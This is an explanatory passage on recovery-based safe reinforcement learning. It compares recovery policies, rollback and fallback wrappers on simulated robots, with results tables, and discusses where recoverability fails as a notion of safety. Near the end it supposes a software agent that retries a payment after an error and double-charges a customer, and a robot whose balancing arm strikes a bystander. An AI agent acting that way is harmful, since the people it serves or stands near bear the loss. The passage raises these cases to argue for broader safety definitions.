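In *SafeExplorer*, Daneshmand, Khadiv and colleagues (2026) measured how often recovery succeeded on three simulated robots: the half-cheetah and the four-legged Ant and Unitree Go1. A recovery policy, trained in advance to stand and stabilise, took over whenever the robot's height or tilt left a safe region around the upright pose. They replayed recoveries from the states where a trained policy had needed them. Recovery succeeded in 97% to 100% of replays on the half-cheetah and Go1, but only 70% to 91% on Ant. These figures come from one representative run per robot.

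Ant's recovery policy was weaker partly because its training heavily penalised large control signals. The resulting caution made the robot less safe by limiting how forcefully it could correct a tilt.

The table shows the average number of falls during training and Ant's final reward, over ten runs. Daneshmand and colleagues adapted two earlier recovery methods, Recovery RL and Safe Legged, to work with PPO. CPO and PPO-Lagrangian limit the expected number of falls instead of using a recovery policy.

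| Method | Half-cheetah falls | Go1 falls | Ant falls | Ant reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO, no recovery | 3,899 | 17,458 | 37,600 | 259 |
| Recovery RL, adapted | 1,298 | 1,753 | 51,987 | 76 |
| Safe Legged, adapted | 1,135 | 5,410 | 55,202 | 70 |
| CPO | 17 | 37,364 | 838 | 1,153 |
| PPO-Lagrangian | 9 | 12,859 | 3,586 | 1,530 |
| SafeExplorer | 15 | 830 | 866 | 2,698 |

On Ant, the two earlier recovery methods led to more falls than no recovery at all. Their rewards were low, as in policy collapse, but not because the agent was too cautious. With Recovery RL, it fell about once every 154 steps.

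Daneshmand and colleagues attribute these failures to a feedback cycle. The robot enters an unsafe state and relies on the recovery policy, which often fails. Training does not teach the main policy to avoid that state on its own, so the robot keeps returning to it. These methods make the problem worse by recording the main policy's proposed action instead of the recovery action the robot carried out, so training attributes the results of the recovery action to the proposed one.

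SafeExplorer changes training in three ways:

- The main policy learns only from actions it chose itself, inside the safe region. What happens during recovery still affects the return of those actions.
- A state that triggers recovery gets its value from the actual outcome. If recovery takes k steps and succeeds, the value is γ^k times the value of the state where the main policy resumes. With γ = 0.99, a 50-step recovery to a state worth 100 is worth 60.5. A failed recovery gets only the discounted penalty for falling.
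- The main policy imitates recovery actions, but only from recoveries that succeeded.

The safe region also grows during training, so the main policy gradually takes over more of the balancing.

The third change mattered most on Ant. Adding it raised the final reward by about 2,500 points, and all ten runs reached the target of 2,250. Without it, no version reached the target in more than two of ten runs. With the recovery policy switched off after training, the SafeExplorer agent still earned 3,124 on Ant and fell 90 times in the evaluation, while PPO earned 299 and fell 939 times. The SafeExplorer agent had learned to keep its balance on its own on Ant, but on Go1 it still depended on the recovery policy for part of its reward.

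SafeExplorer had 43 times fewer falls than PPO on Ant and 21 times fewer on Go1, but counting the falls from training its recovery policy beforehand reduces these figures to 2.0 and 2.8. Training several agents with the same recovery policy would spread those earlier falls across them. On another walking robot, poor recovery policies caused about three times as many falls as PPO and prevented the robot from learning the task. Daneshmand and colleagues recommend measuring how often a recovery policy succeeds before using it in training.

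### Undoing a harmful step

Sorstkins and colleagues' method restores the previous state directly. Their agent learns a table of Q-values and undoes a step if its estimated value is far below what the agent expected. They tested it for 100,000 episodes each on CliffWalking and Taxi, where the agent has to pick up and deliver a passenger.

| Agent | CliffWalking: reward / falls | Taxi: reward / illegal actions |
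|---|---|---|
| Ordinary Q-learning | −399.8 / 2.21 | −1,652.9 / 110.2 |
| Penalty for irreversible actions only | −427.5 / 2.38 | −1,686.1 / 111.8 |
| Rollback only | −174.9 / 0.004 | −551.8 / 0.03 |
| Both, with larger corrections after bad steps | −179.8 / 0.004 | −567.1 / 0.07 |

Rollback alone produced the whole improvement, but the agents apparently kept attempting the bad moves. In Taxi, the full method used 111.5 rollbacks per episode, about the same as the number of illegal actions under ordinary Q-learning. The reported rewards also add up only if an undone step carries no penalty, not even the usual 1 point per move. The experiment therefore shows how valuable an undo function is, but not that the agent learned to behave more safely.

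The penalty made both agents worse. It subtracts λ(1 − Φ), where Φ is the action's estimated reversibility. In CliffWalking, λ was 0.6 and Φ started at 0.1, so an untried action lost 0.54 points. The term therefore acts as an uncertainty penalty and has the same drawback. In Taxi, Φ started low, so the agent treated ordinary driving as irreversible and performed worse.

Sorstkins and colleagues describe an earlier method that learns whether actions are reversible from the order in which states appear. If a broken vase only ever appears after an intact one, breaking the vase is probably irreversible. An agent using this method can avoid such actions but cannot undo them. Rollback needs a saved state to return to, which is easy to provide in a simulated grid or a document with a version history but not for a robot that has dropped a glass.

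### A fallback with a guarantee

Malaniya, Bolychev and Osinenko (2026), in *A Universal Policy Wrapper With Guarantees*, combine a trained policy with a slower but dependable fallback policy that is known to reach a goal and stay there. Their method, CALF-Wrapper, uses the trained policy's critic to choose between the two. Outside the goal, the trained policy acts in two cases:

- The critic's value for the current state exceeds the stored best value by at least ν.
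- A random draw permits it, with a probability that shrinks over time.

The fallback acts in all other cases. If the critic's values have an upper limit, they can exceed their previous maximum by ν only a finite number of times. The random permissions also run out eventually. From then on the fallback acts alone, so the combined policy reaches the goal with the same guaranteed probability as the fallback.

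This guarantee concerns the long run. In the task where the robot has to balance a pendulum upright, ν is 0.0155 and the upper limit is 0, so a critic value that starts at −300 could set about 19,000 records. A test episode lasts 200 steps. Malaniya and colleagues also derive bounds on the time needed, under stronger assumptions.

The next table shows results with well-trained policies and a setting that limits the trained policy's freedom. Each row is an average over 100 trials, and the combined policy reached the goal in every trial.

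| Task | Return, fallback alone | Return, combined | Steps taken by the fallback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | −373 | −203 | 85% |
| Swinging up a pole on a cart | −763 | −481 | 85% |
| Underwater vehicle | −660 | −498 | 83% |
| Robot collecting a treasure | −30 | 33 | 56% |

The fallback took most of the steps, partly because it always acts once the goal has been reached, which can be a large part of the episode. Returns were still much higher than with the fallback alone. The trained policy contributes mostly on the way to the goal, where bold actions can help most. On the pendulum, the trained policy alone reached the goal in only 77% of trials and had a return of −341.

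Giving the trained policy more freedom can keep the robot from reaching its goal. In the treasure task, one setting reduced the fallback's share to 28%. The return barely changed, at 34, but the robot ended at the goal in only 6% of trials. A poorly trained policy can also do damage on the way to the goal, since CALF-Wrapper does not prevent violations of safety limits. With one such policy, the underwater vehicle still always reached its goal, but its return fell to −1,889.

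### Where the distinction breaks down

Some harm appears only after the agent seems to have recovered. A patient's blood values may return to normal a week after a treatment that causes organ damage years later. A check that ends at step T will count this as a successful recovery. The safety margin in *Recovery-Guided Model-Based Diffusion for Safety-Critical Legged Locomotion* has no time limit, but it covers only what the designer measures. If every recovery wears down a robot's knee joint, a state that records only joint angles and speeds looks the same after the hundredth recovery as after the first. A designer who anticipates the wear could solve this by adding it to the state.

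An agent may also be able to recover from each error alone but not from all of them together. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Recovery-based Shielding with Gaussian Process Dynamics Models* (2026) guarantees a total risk of ε only if the risks allowed at each step add up to ε. If the steps are independent, a 0.1% risk at each of 1,000 steps gives a 63% chance of at least one failure. On Ant, where 8.7% of recoveries with SafeExplorer ended in a fall, ten independent recoveries would include at least one fall 60% of the time.

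Limiting the total risk across all steps makes the agent cautious again. A 1% limit over 1,000 steps allows an average risk of 0.001% per step, and confirming a risk that low takes about 300,000 trials without a failure. An agent with less evidence would have to treat many harmless errors as unacceptable.

Errors with a shared cause are even harder to undo. One technician can free a stuck hospital robot in ten minutes, but if a software update stops fifty robots at the same time, they may block the corridors for hours.

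The most serious objection is that an error the agent can recover from may still harm other people. Lin and colleagues' humanoid regains its balance by quickly lowering its body and waving its arms. In a crowded room, an arm could hit someone. If the robot were upright again within its time and cost limits, the test would count a success even though a person had been injured. Similarly, a software agent that repeats a payment after an error message may complete its task but charge the customer twice.

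Defining safety to include other people's injuries and losses solves part of this problem. The designer then has to treat such harm as an unacceptable outcome with its own limit, and apply that limit to both the main and recovery policies. A cost limit alone is not enough, because it can allow a recovery that costs the robot's owner little but harms a bystander.
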